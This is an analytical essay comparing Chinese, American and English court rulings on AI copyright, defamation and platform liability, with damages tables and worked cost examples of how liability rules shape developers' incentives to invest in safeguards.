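The main English judgment is *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided in November 2025. Getty, a stock-photo agency, accused Stability of using millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its claim that the outputs copied its photographs, after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. The court therefore did not decide how English copyright law would treat an AI-generated picture of Ultraman.

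Getty's remaining copyright argument was that the model itself was an infringing copy, which Stability had supplied to people in Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, like a file. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty got permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

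The judge's reasoning in the Getty ruling fits a general model, which retains little of most images it was trained on, better than it fits the small add-on files in the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases. An English judge could probably order a platform to delete such files, as the Hangzhou court did, without contradicting that ruling.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark case because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with its watermarks. Stability argued that users were responsible for what they generated. The judge disagreed because only the company that trained the model had any control over whether the watermarks appeared. The Guangzhou Internet Court went further by holding an operator responsible even though it had only rented its model.

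The American lawsuit closest to the Ultraman case is Disney and Universal's claim against the image service Midjourney, filed in Los Angeles in June 2025. The studios complain that a subscriber who names a character such as Darth Vader gets a recognisable picture of him. A ruling in another case suggests how American courts may approach the claim. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a California federal judge held in August 2024 that artists could sue several image-generation companies on the theory that the model contains copies of their work, a theory that later failed in London.

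The second ruling concerns output. In October 2025 a New York federal judge allowed authors to proceed against OpenAI over a ChatGPT summary of *A Game of Thrones*, because a jury could find the summary too similar to the novel's plot and characters. The judge left fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, for later. Like the Guangzhou court, the judge compared the output with the original and did not need to examine the model itself.

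In March 2026 the US Supreme Court made it harder for copyright owners to hold a company liable for its users' infringement. It ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider is liable for its customers' copying only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. Owners can prove this by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. The Hangzhou Internet Court required only that the platform should have known about the Ultraman add-ons. Under the American test, the licensing company would have to argue that the platform encouraged infringement through its "IP Works" section and its rewards for publishing models. The fake-review tool, which the Hangzhou courts found was aimed at one platform, fits the description of a tailored service well, though that case was about unfair competition.

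Two judges of the federal court in San Francisco disagreed about AI training in rulings issued days apart in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered weak evidence, but wrote that unlicensed training would often be illegal because a flood of AI writing could damage the market for the originals. Alsup's view is close to the Hangzhou court's lenient approach. China's Supreme People's Court has left the question open, so neither country has a national answer.

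### Precedent and guidance from the top court

A common-law judgment can bind other courts, which a Chinese typical case cannot do, but few of the AI rulings have that force. *Anderson* binds the federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California, where many technology companies are based. *Garcia* and *Walters* are trial-court decisions that no other judge has to follow, and the Canadian tribunal's decisions bind only the parties to each dispute. The New York ruling on Buffalo binds the state's courts, but the judges limited it to its unusual facts.

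China's Supreme People's Court can make its views known nationwide much faster than the US Supreme Court can. It adopted the voice actor Yin's case as a typical case 13 months after a trial court decided it, and the 2026 Opinion gave every court the same list of factors for judging fault. The US Supreme Court has to wait for a suitable appeal and may decline it, as it did with Section 230. A Chinese developer can therefore read national guidance in one document, while an American developer has to compare rulings from several states. But American judges publish their full reasons and dissents, so outsiders can see that three of the seven judges on New York's highest court thought the Buffalo families should have their trial.

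The Chinese courts also decided faster. Liang got his judgment within five months of filing, and the Guangzhou Internet Court took just over a month to decide the first Ultraman case. Nylah Anderson's mother sued in 2022 and waited until August 2024 to learn that Section 230 did not block her claims. Getty waited almost three years for its judgment in England.

### Juries, evidence and money

Juries decide many civil trials in the United States but few in England, and a tribunal member sitting alone decided Moffatt's claim. The use of juries is therefore mainly a difference between American and Chinese courts. Kaley's jury heard evidence for five weeks and then decided whether Meta and YouTube had been careless. Juries are hard for companies to predict, which helps explain why Meta and Snap paid to avoid a second one.

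Access to evidence may matter more than juries. In American litigation, discovery lets each side demand the other's relevant documents before trial and question its employees under oath. English courts also order parties to disclose documents. Chinese claimants depend more on the judge, who can order disclosure under the 2026 Opinion. Discovery suits a claimant who does not yet know what the company's files contain, while the Chinese rule works best when the claimant can already name the record, such as a car's sensor log.

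Discovery helps only plaintiffs whose claims survive long enough to reach it. The Buffalo families lost on the wording of their complaints, so they could not test their theory against the platforms' internal records. In the Chinese case about Tang's post, the platform had to justify its detector in an ordinary trial over a short comment, a case that an American lawyer would seldom find worth bringing.

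Chinese law allows punitive damages only where a statute provides for them, so most of the AI judgments award compensation alone. The celebrity in the bookkeeping app case won 203,000 yuan, about US$29,000. Kaley's award was roughly 200 times as large, and half of it was punitive damages. The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because Chinese courts have awarded far more to companies with valuable copyrights than to individuals. Tencent's 2022 award against Douyin was worth US$4.4 million.

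American awards also grow because lawyers can combine claims. In a class action, a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Writers did this in *Bartz*, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. In the social media litigation, thousands of people have sued separately, and the courts try a few test cases so that both sides can estimate what the rest are worth. Chinese claimants in Kaley's position would normally have to bring their own suits, though a state prosecutor can bring a public-interest case.

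Governments also sue. Meta agreed in August 2026 to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory over harm to teenagers, and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for them, according to Claims Journal. In New Mexico, a jury had already imposed a $375 million penalty, and Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that a judge later added $567 million for measures to protect young users. These suits do part of the CAC's job in China. The CAC's campaigns get promises from many platforms within months but cost them little, while the American states took years and obtained both money and changes to the apps.

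Settlements leave gaps in the American public record, as selective publication does in China. TikTok and Snap settled with Kaley for undisclosed sums before her trial, and the *Garcia* settlement ended the best chance of an appeal ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. American companies can pay to avoid an unfavourable precedent, so the known cases are not a fair sample of what claimants usually receive in either country.

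The table shows the main differences. In cases about false output, the courts apply much the same test, and outcomes differ mostly because the facts differ.

| Question | Chinese answer | Common-law answer | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is recommending content the platform's own act? | The uploader infringes directly. Recommending can raise the platform's duty of care, though courts differ on whether an algorithm alone does so | American courts disagree on whether Section 230 covers recommendations. A Los Angeles jury found the design of the apps negligent | American courts have to interpret an immunity that Chinese law does not have |
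| Is a chatbot a product or a service? | A service, so the claimant must prove fault | One Florida judge treated an app as a product for claims about its design, and the parties then settled | Liang complained of a false statement, while Setzer's mother complained of the app's design |
| Who answers for false output? | The provider, if it was at fault, with more care expected for accusations against named people | The company, if it was negligent. OpenAI won in Georgia and Air Canada lost in British Columbia | The gap is small, and results depend on what the chatbot is for and whether anyone suffered a loss |
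| Who answers for copied output? | The service itself in Guangzhou, and in Hangzhou a platform that should have known | American law requires intent from a company that only helps its users. An English judge held that a general model is not an infringing copy | Chinese courts infer fault from a character's fame, while the US Supreme Court looks for a purpose |
| How does a claimant get the company's records? | Through a judge's order, with an adverse inference if the company refuses | Through discovery or disclosure before trial, if the claim survives | Chinese procedure depends more on the judge, and American procedure on the parties |

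## What the rulings give developers reason to do

The prospect of paying compensation can change what companies do before any harm happens. Lawyers already advise clients on that basis. Zhao writes that a company's training data, safeguards, technical records and handling of complaints may affect a later ruling on its liability. Whether a developer follows this advice depends on how much the precautions cost and how much it expects to lose without them.

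### The economics of liability

Under fault liability, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so it has reason to pay for a precaution that costs less than the damages it would otherwise expect to pay. For example, a 1% chance of a 500,000-yuan award has an expected cost of 5,000 yuan, so a precaution that removes the risk is worth buying for less than that. Some scholars define carelessness this way. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives their formula, P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the loss and B is usually the burden of preventing it, and notes that others dispute it. The 2026 Opinion gives judges a list of factors instead of a formula.

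Under no-fault liability, the company pays even for harm that remains after it has taken every sensible precaution. It still has reason to take those precautions, because they reduce what it pays. It may also offer less of a risky service, or stop offering it.

Fault and no-fault liability can be closer in practice than in theory. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says American no-fault liability for products has moved back towards fault. Someone suing over a bad design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and someone suing over a missing warning has to show that the warnings were inadequate.

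### A filter that costs 2 million yuan

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year a chatbot falsely accuses 400 private individuals of crimes, and each of them suffers 20,000 yuan of harm, or 8 million yuan in total. A filter that holds back unconfirmed accusations would cost the company 2 million yuan a year and protect 300 of them, preventing 6 million yuan of harm. Society would therefore be 4 million yuan better off with the filter.

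The table shows the company's yearly costs. It assumes that successful claimants receive full compensation, that dealing with a notice costs the company 1,000 yuan, and that nobody has legal fees.

| Rule | All victims come forward, no filter | All victims come forward, filter | One victim in 20 comes forward, no filter | One victim in 20 comes forward, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | 6,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 300,000 | 2,000,000 |
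| Duty triggered by notice | 400,000 | 2,100,000 | 20,000 | 2,005,000 |
| No-fault liability | 8,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 400,000 | 2,100,000 |

If every victim claims, the company buys the filter under either fault or no-fault liability. Under fault liability, a company without the filter owes money only for the 300 cases the filter would have prevented. It is not at fault for the other 100 if it has the filter.

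If the company's duty begins only when it receives notice, it never buys the filter, because it can block each accusation when the complaint arrives and owe nothing for earlier harm. Article 7 of the 2026 Opinion creates this kind of duty if read narrowly. On the broader reading, a judge could find the company at fault for having no filter, and the first row would apply.

The choice between fault and no-fault liability can affect whether the company offers the feature at all. Suppose answering questions about people earns it 3 million yuan a year before the costs of the filter and compensation. Under fault liability, it buys the filter and keeps 1 million. Under no-fault liability, it also owes 2 million yuan to the remaining 100 victims, so it loses 1 million and has reason to drop the feature. Dropping it is a good result unless users value the feature at over 1 million yuan more than they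 pay for it.

If only one victim in 20 comes forward, the company does not buy the filter under any rule. Under fault liability, the filter pays for itself only if at least 100 of the 300 victims whose harm it would prevent win full compensation. If the average award is 10,000 yuan, at least 200 have to win. If the average award is below about 6,700 yuan, the filter costs more than it saves even if all 300 win.

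Few people harmed by AI are likely to sue. According to People's Court Daily, people whose faces or voices have been copied have difficulty proving their case, lack channels for complaints and face the cost of a lawsuit. Many people harmed by a false chatbot answer never see it. Users know at once when a platform penalizes them, and they can sue under their contract with it, which helps explain why disputes over penalties are so common.

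### Who in the supply chain should pay

An AI product often involves several companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the work of Steven Shavell, an economist of accident law, to these cases. Under this approach, liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties could each reduce it, exempting one from liability gives that party too little reason to invest in safety.

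The ruling on the voice actor Yin fits this principle well, because the software company, which could easily have asked for Yin's consent, had to pay while the app operator did not. The first Ultraman ruling fits less well, because the company that trained the image model was not a defendant.

Making AI developers liable might not raise spending on safety much. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of an AI developer and the firms that build on its system. The developer's liability raises investment in safety directly, but it also lowers everybody's profits, leaving less to invest. In one version, the developer charges the other firms more for access, and investment does not change. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but a Chinese developer could also recover its costs by charging business customers more.

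### What companies have paid

The awards below are the amounts in yuan that courts ordered companies to pay in the main Chinese cases, including any costs the court added.

| Dispute | Court | Award | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's series on Douyin | Xi'an Intermediate People's Court | More than 32.4 million | Douyin said it would appeal |
| iQIYI's drama on Toutiao | Haidian District People's Court | 2 million | None reported |
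| Yin's cloned voice | Beijing Internet Court | 250,000 | Two companies had to apologise |
| Celebrity companion in a bookkeeping app | Beijing Internet Court | 203,000 | Public apology |
| Tool for writing fake reviews | Hangzhou Internet Court | 100,000 | Order to stop |
| Ultraman add-ons | Hangzhou Internet Court | 30,000 | Order to delete pictures and add-ons |
| Ultraman pictures | Guangzhou Internet Court | 10,000 | Order to block close likenesses |
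| Douyin's contact suggestions | Beijing Internet Court | 5,231 | Order to delete the user's data |
| Medusa add-on | Jinshan District People's Court | None from the platform | The user paid 50,000 |
| Tang's hidden post | Beijing Internet Court | None | Order to restore the post |
| False conviction of Li Xiaoliang | Nanjing courts | None | Written apology |
| Liang's wrong campus | Hangzhou Internet Court | None | Claim dismissed |

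The two large awards went to companies that owned popular series. No individual received more than 250,000 yuan, and the company in the invented example would have to lose eight cases of that size in a year to match the cost of its filter. Claimants usually got far less than they asked for. Yin won about 42% of the claim, iQIYI about 7%, and the Ultraman licensing company 10% in Hangzhou and 3% in Guangzhou.

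Complying with a court order can cost more than paying the damages. An operator that has to keep Ultraman out of its pictures needs a filter, and adding other famous characters to that filter takes little extra work. But an order covers only what the claimant complained of, and the operator doesn't have to add other characters until somebody else complains.

### The threat of losing the market

The CAC can cost a company much more than a court can by cutting it off from its users. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Angela Huyue Zhang, 2024) describes two examples. In April 2018 Toutiao temporarily disappeared from Chinese app stores for circulating inappropriate content. Its owner, ByteDance, blamed algorithms that recommended videos by popularity and users' preferences without judging the videos' quality or truth. The authorities made ByteDance combine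 AI with human oversight. In 2023 Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rules on generative AI took effect.

If the chatbot in the example earns 100,000 yuan a day, five days offline would cost more than the table's three awards to individuals combined, and 20 days would cost as much as the filter.

But the company would spend its money on preventing whatever is likely to get its chatbot removed. Given the CAC's priorities, a developer has strong reason to file its model, label its output and block pornography and banned political topics. A filter against false accusations does much less to prevent removal. If regulators began to test chatbots for such accusations, a one-in-three chance of losing 60 days' income would be enough to justify the filter, since the expected loss is also 2 million yuan.

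### Warnings and complaint channels

Warnings are the least expensive precaution in the Chinese rulings, and they counted in favour of Liang's developer. Xu Wei adds that a notice about unreliable content is also relevant to whether a false answer damages a person's reputation at all, since the damage depends on readers believing it. But Xu observes that users trust AI more as it becomes more accurate and convincing, so general warnings may protect people less as the answers improve. A specific warning on a question about a drug dose or an appeal deadline is more useful because users see it when they are about to rely on the answer.

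The Liang ruling also removed one reason to improve a chatbot's behaviour. Sixth Tone reports that in 2025 another AI system offered a security guard 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company and proposed a date, but no deal followed. Developers are generally not bound by such offers, so they have little legal reason to spend money preventing them, though they may do so to avoid embarrassment.

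A complaint channel does more for safety because it can stop a harm from recurring. Article 7 gives a company reason to answer complaints quickly but not to make complaining easy, because every notice creates a duty. Courts can correct this by treating a hidden or missing channel as evidence of fault, as the Guangzhou Internet Court did in the Ultraman case.

A company also learns from complaints, but what it learns can be used against it in court. If 30 people report that its AI falsely said they had criminal convictions, the next person can argue that the company should have known about the problem. A company that handles each report separately and never looks for a pattern has less incriminating evidence in its files. Judges would encourage better practice by asking what a careful company would have concluded from the complaints.

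### Accuracy that matches the industry

The industry-average standard in Liang's case gives companies reason to match their competitors but not to do better. In the invented example, if no competitor has a filter against false accusations, a court that follows this standard might find the company not at fault, which would cut its expected bill from 6 million yuan to nothing.

Article 3 of the 2026 Opinion leaves judges free to apply a stricter test. If even one court held a developer liable for omitting an affordable safeguard that its competitors also lacked, the whole industry would have reason to install it. No publicised ruling has yet done this for a general chatbot's accuracy.

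Published technical standards could have a similar effect. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a standard for AI agents, such as one from the US standards agency NIST, could become accepted industry practice. Developers would then know what to build, but they would also have reason to do no more than the standard requires, so it would need regular updating.

### Training records and explanations

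The 2026 Opinion gives developers a strong reason to keep records of training data, because a developer that denies copying has to produce them. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that this requirement was the Opinion's biggest breakthrough because it in effect forces companies to open the "black box".

Records do not make a model safer by themselves, but engineers who know where a harmful output came from can remove the source, and a company that has to document its data may notice, before using a voice recording, that it has no consent for it. But developers also have some reason to write vague records, because the courts have not settled whether training on unlicensed works is lawful. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026), a review of Chinese rulings, finds that many Chinese legal theories favour developers.

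Developers have less reason to keep logs of what a system told its users, because outside copyright a missing log usually hurts the victim's case. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the company controlled the logging. If Chinese judges adopted that view, a company that chose to keep no logs would run the same risk as one that refused to hand them over. When an AI agent carries out tasks on its own, logs may be the only way to establish whether the user, the developer or another company's tool caused a loss.

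The duty to explain in Tang's case could make penalties fairer if platforms stop punishing people on a detector's score alone, but it will only add paperwork if they just learn to write plausible reasons. Platforms also have reason to hide a post when they are unsure about it, because the CAC pursues them for leaving AI content unlabelled, while a user who wins in court usually gets the post restored and no money.

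### What open-source developers disclose

The 2026 Opinion's relief for open-source developers depends partly on what they disclose. The day after the Opinion appeared, the lawyer You Yunting examined the licences of four leading Chinese models in *最高院出台新规* (2026): DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. All four licences disclaimed responsibility for what users did with the models, but none described the models' risks.

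You attributes the short licences to industry habit and competition, because customers' lawyers approve a familiar text faster. He expects companies to rewrite them soon. He recommends that companies state the model's intended uses, known limitations, prohibited uses and possible harms, such as fake images of real people, and give users a way to report weaknesses. Courts might also accept risk disclosures in a technical report or on a page published with the model.

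Disclosing a model's risks and prohibited uses would take little effort and improve safety only slightly. A small company that builds on the model would learn what to test, but a list of prohibited uses would not deter someone who wants to make fake sexual images. Disclosure would improve the model itself only if judges asked how the developer knew about the risks. The developer would then have to test the model before describing it, and might fix some of the problems it found.

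### Have companies changed?

The best evidence comes from companies that were sued. The Hangzhou and Shanghai platforms both tightened their controls after the Ultraman and Medusa lawsuits began, and the lawsuits probably caused the changes, given their timing and subject. These are only two companies, though, and nobody has published figures on how much infringing material remained.

Some changes did more to solve the company's legal problem than the victim's. Baidu's AI assistant, for example, stopped discussing Li Xiaoliang. Douyin and iQIYI ended their dispute with a cooperation agreement, which was a good outcome for two large companies, but an actor or a lawyer could hardly get such an agreement.

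The platforms' published algorithm rules and May 2026 commitments are weaker evidence of the courts' influence, because they followed pressure from regulators. They suggest that such pressure gets a quick response from many companies at once, though the commitments don't prove that the companies changed their practices.

To test whether a ruling made chatbots more accurate, researchers could ask each one the same thousand questions about private individuals every month, before and after the ruling, and count the false accusations. If errors fell faster in Chinese chatbots than in comparable foreign ones after the Nanjing ruling or the 2026 Opinion, the courts would be a plausible cause. Without the foreign comparison, a fall could just reflect better technology.

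### Do lenient courts subsidise the industry?

In economic terms, victims subsidize a company that does not pay for the harm it causes. In the example with few claims, the chatbot company pays 300,000 yuan under fault liability and its victims bear the other 7.7 million.

Zhang argues that Chinese AI rules signal support for growth while offering the public little protection. The government makes AI policy but also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them strictly. She adds that courts are expected to follow the central government's policy. She cites the Beijing Internet Court's 2023 decision to protect the copyright in an AI-generated image. The presiding judge defended the decision partly by saying it would encourage people to use AI. She thinks leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American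 and European competitors but lead to accidents if regulation lags behind the technology.

Zhang wrote that nobody had yet used the new AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for infringement, but the Guangzhou Internet Court relied on them against the Ultraman operator in February 2024. Companies have also lost cases over a cloned voice and a false conviction. Still, the small awards support Zhang's broader point, as does the Supreme People's Court's annual report. According to *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026), the report said that judges had correctly applied a "margin for error" for innovation.

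Regulators deter companies from running unfiled services and producing banned content, because a developer can lose its whole market for either. They are a weaker deterrent against false statements about private people, copied voices that few listeners recognise and bad advice, which seldom lead to removal from an app store. The common argument that courts can be lenient because regulators already deter companies is therefore weak in those cases. Sun Haoliang, the law professor who wrote about the Opinion for Legal Daily, treats courts, regulators, legislation and industry self-discipline as complements, which is more convincing than treating one as a substitute for another.

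A commentary in Beijing News argues that blanket no-fault liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt large firms. A large company can spread the cost of a lawsuit over millions of users, but a small one might close after a single bad case. Zhang (2023) had argued nearly the opposite, that shielding large technology firms from accountability could entrench their dominance and eventually stifle innovation. Both effects are possible, depending on the rule. Charging companies for the harm they caused would cost a small developer with few users less than a large one, but requiring every company to buy the same expensive filter would favour the large one.

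Insurance could reduce the danger to small firms. If a developer faces a 1% yearly risk of a 10-million-yuan award, an insurer could cover it for about 100,000 yuan a year plus its own costs, and offer a discount for good safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that no-fault liability generally works well with this kind of control by insurers. This depends on whether insurers can estimate the risk, which is difficult for a new technology with few court awards.

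Chinese tort scholars disagree about the right liability rule. Xu Wei describes four camps, which favour fault liability, presumed fault, no-fault liability, or different rules for different uses. He would keep a provider's damages low and exclude further harm from the false content, such as harm caused when readers spread it. This would protect developers from unpredictable claims but also reduce the expected bill in the worked example. If courts followed him, more of the pressure on developers would have to come from court orders and regulators.

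Presumed fault would be a reasonable compromise for serious false accusations, but it would need legislation. A company with good filters and records could still defend itself, and the victim would not have to prove what went wrong inside the software.

### Severe misuse and loss of control

None of the publicised Chinese suits concerns an AI system that helped someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or that escaped its operators' control. The rules in these cases would give developers little reason to prepare for such events. Article 7 depends on a notice, which comes too late if the first misuse is a disaster. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that developers should be able to blame a user who bypasses their safeguards only if the method was sophisticated. That would give developers reason to block easy methods before anyone uses them.

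A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company worth 50 million yuan runs a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of causing 5 billion yuan of harm. The expected harm is 5 million yuan a year, but the company expects to pay only 50,000 yuan. It has no financial reason to spend 2 million yuan on removing the risk, even if liability is no-fault and every victim sues.

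Rules that apply before anyone is hurt, such as compulsory testing or a ban on dangerous uses, do not depend on whether the company could pay for the harm. China's filing procedure includes testing large models before release, but Zhang points out that the interim measures on generative AI exempt research, development and business use when the service is not open to the public. A developer whose experimental system got out of control could therefore fall outside both the filing procedure and the notice rule.
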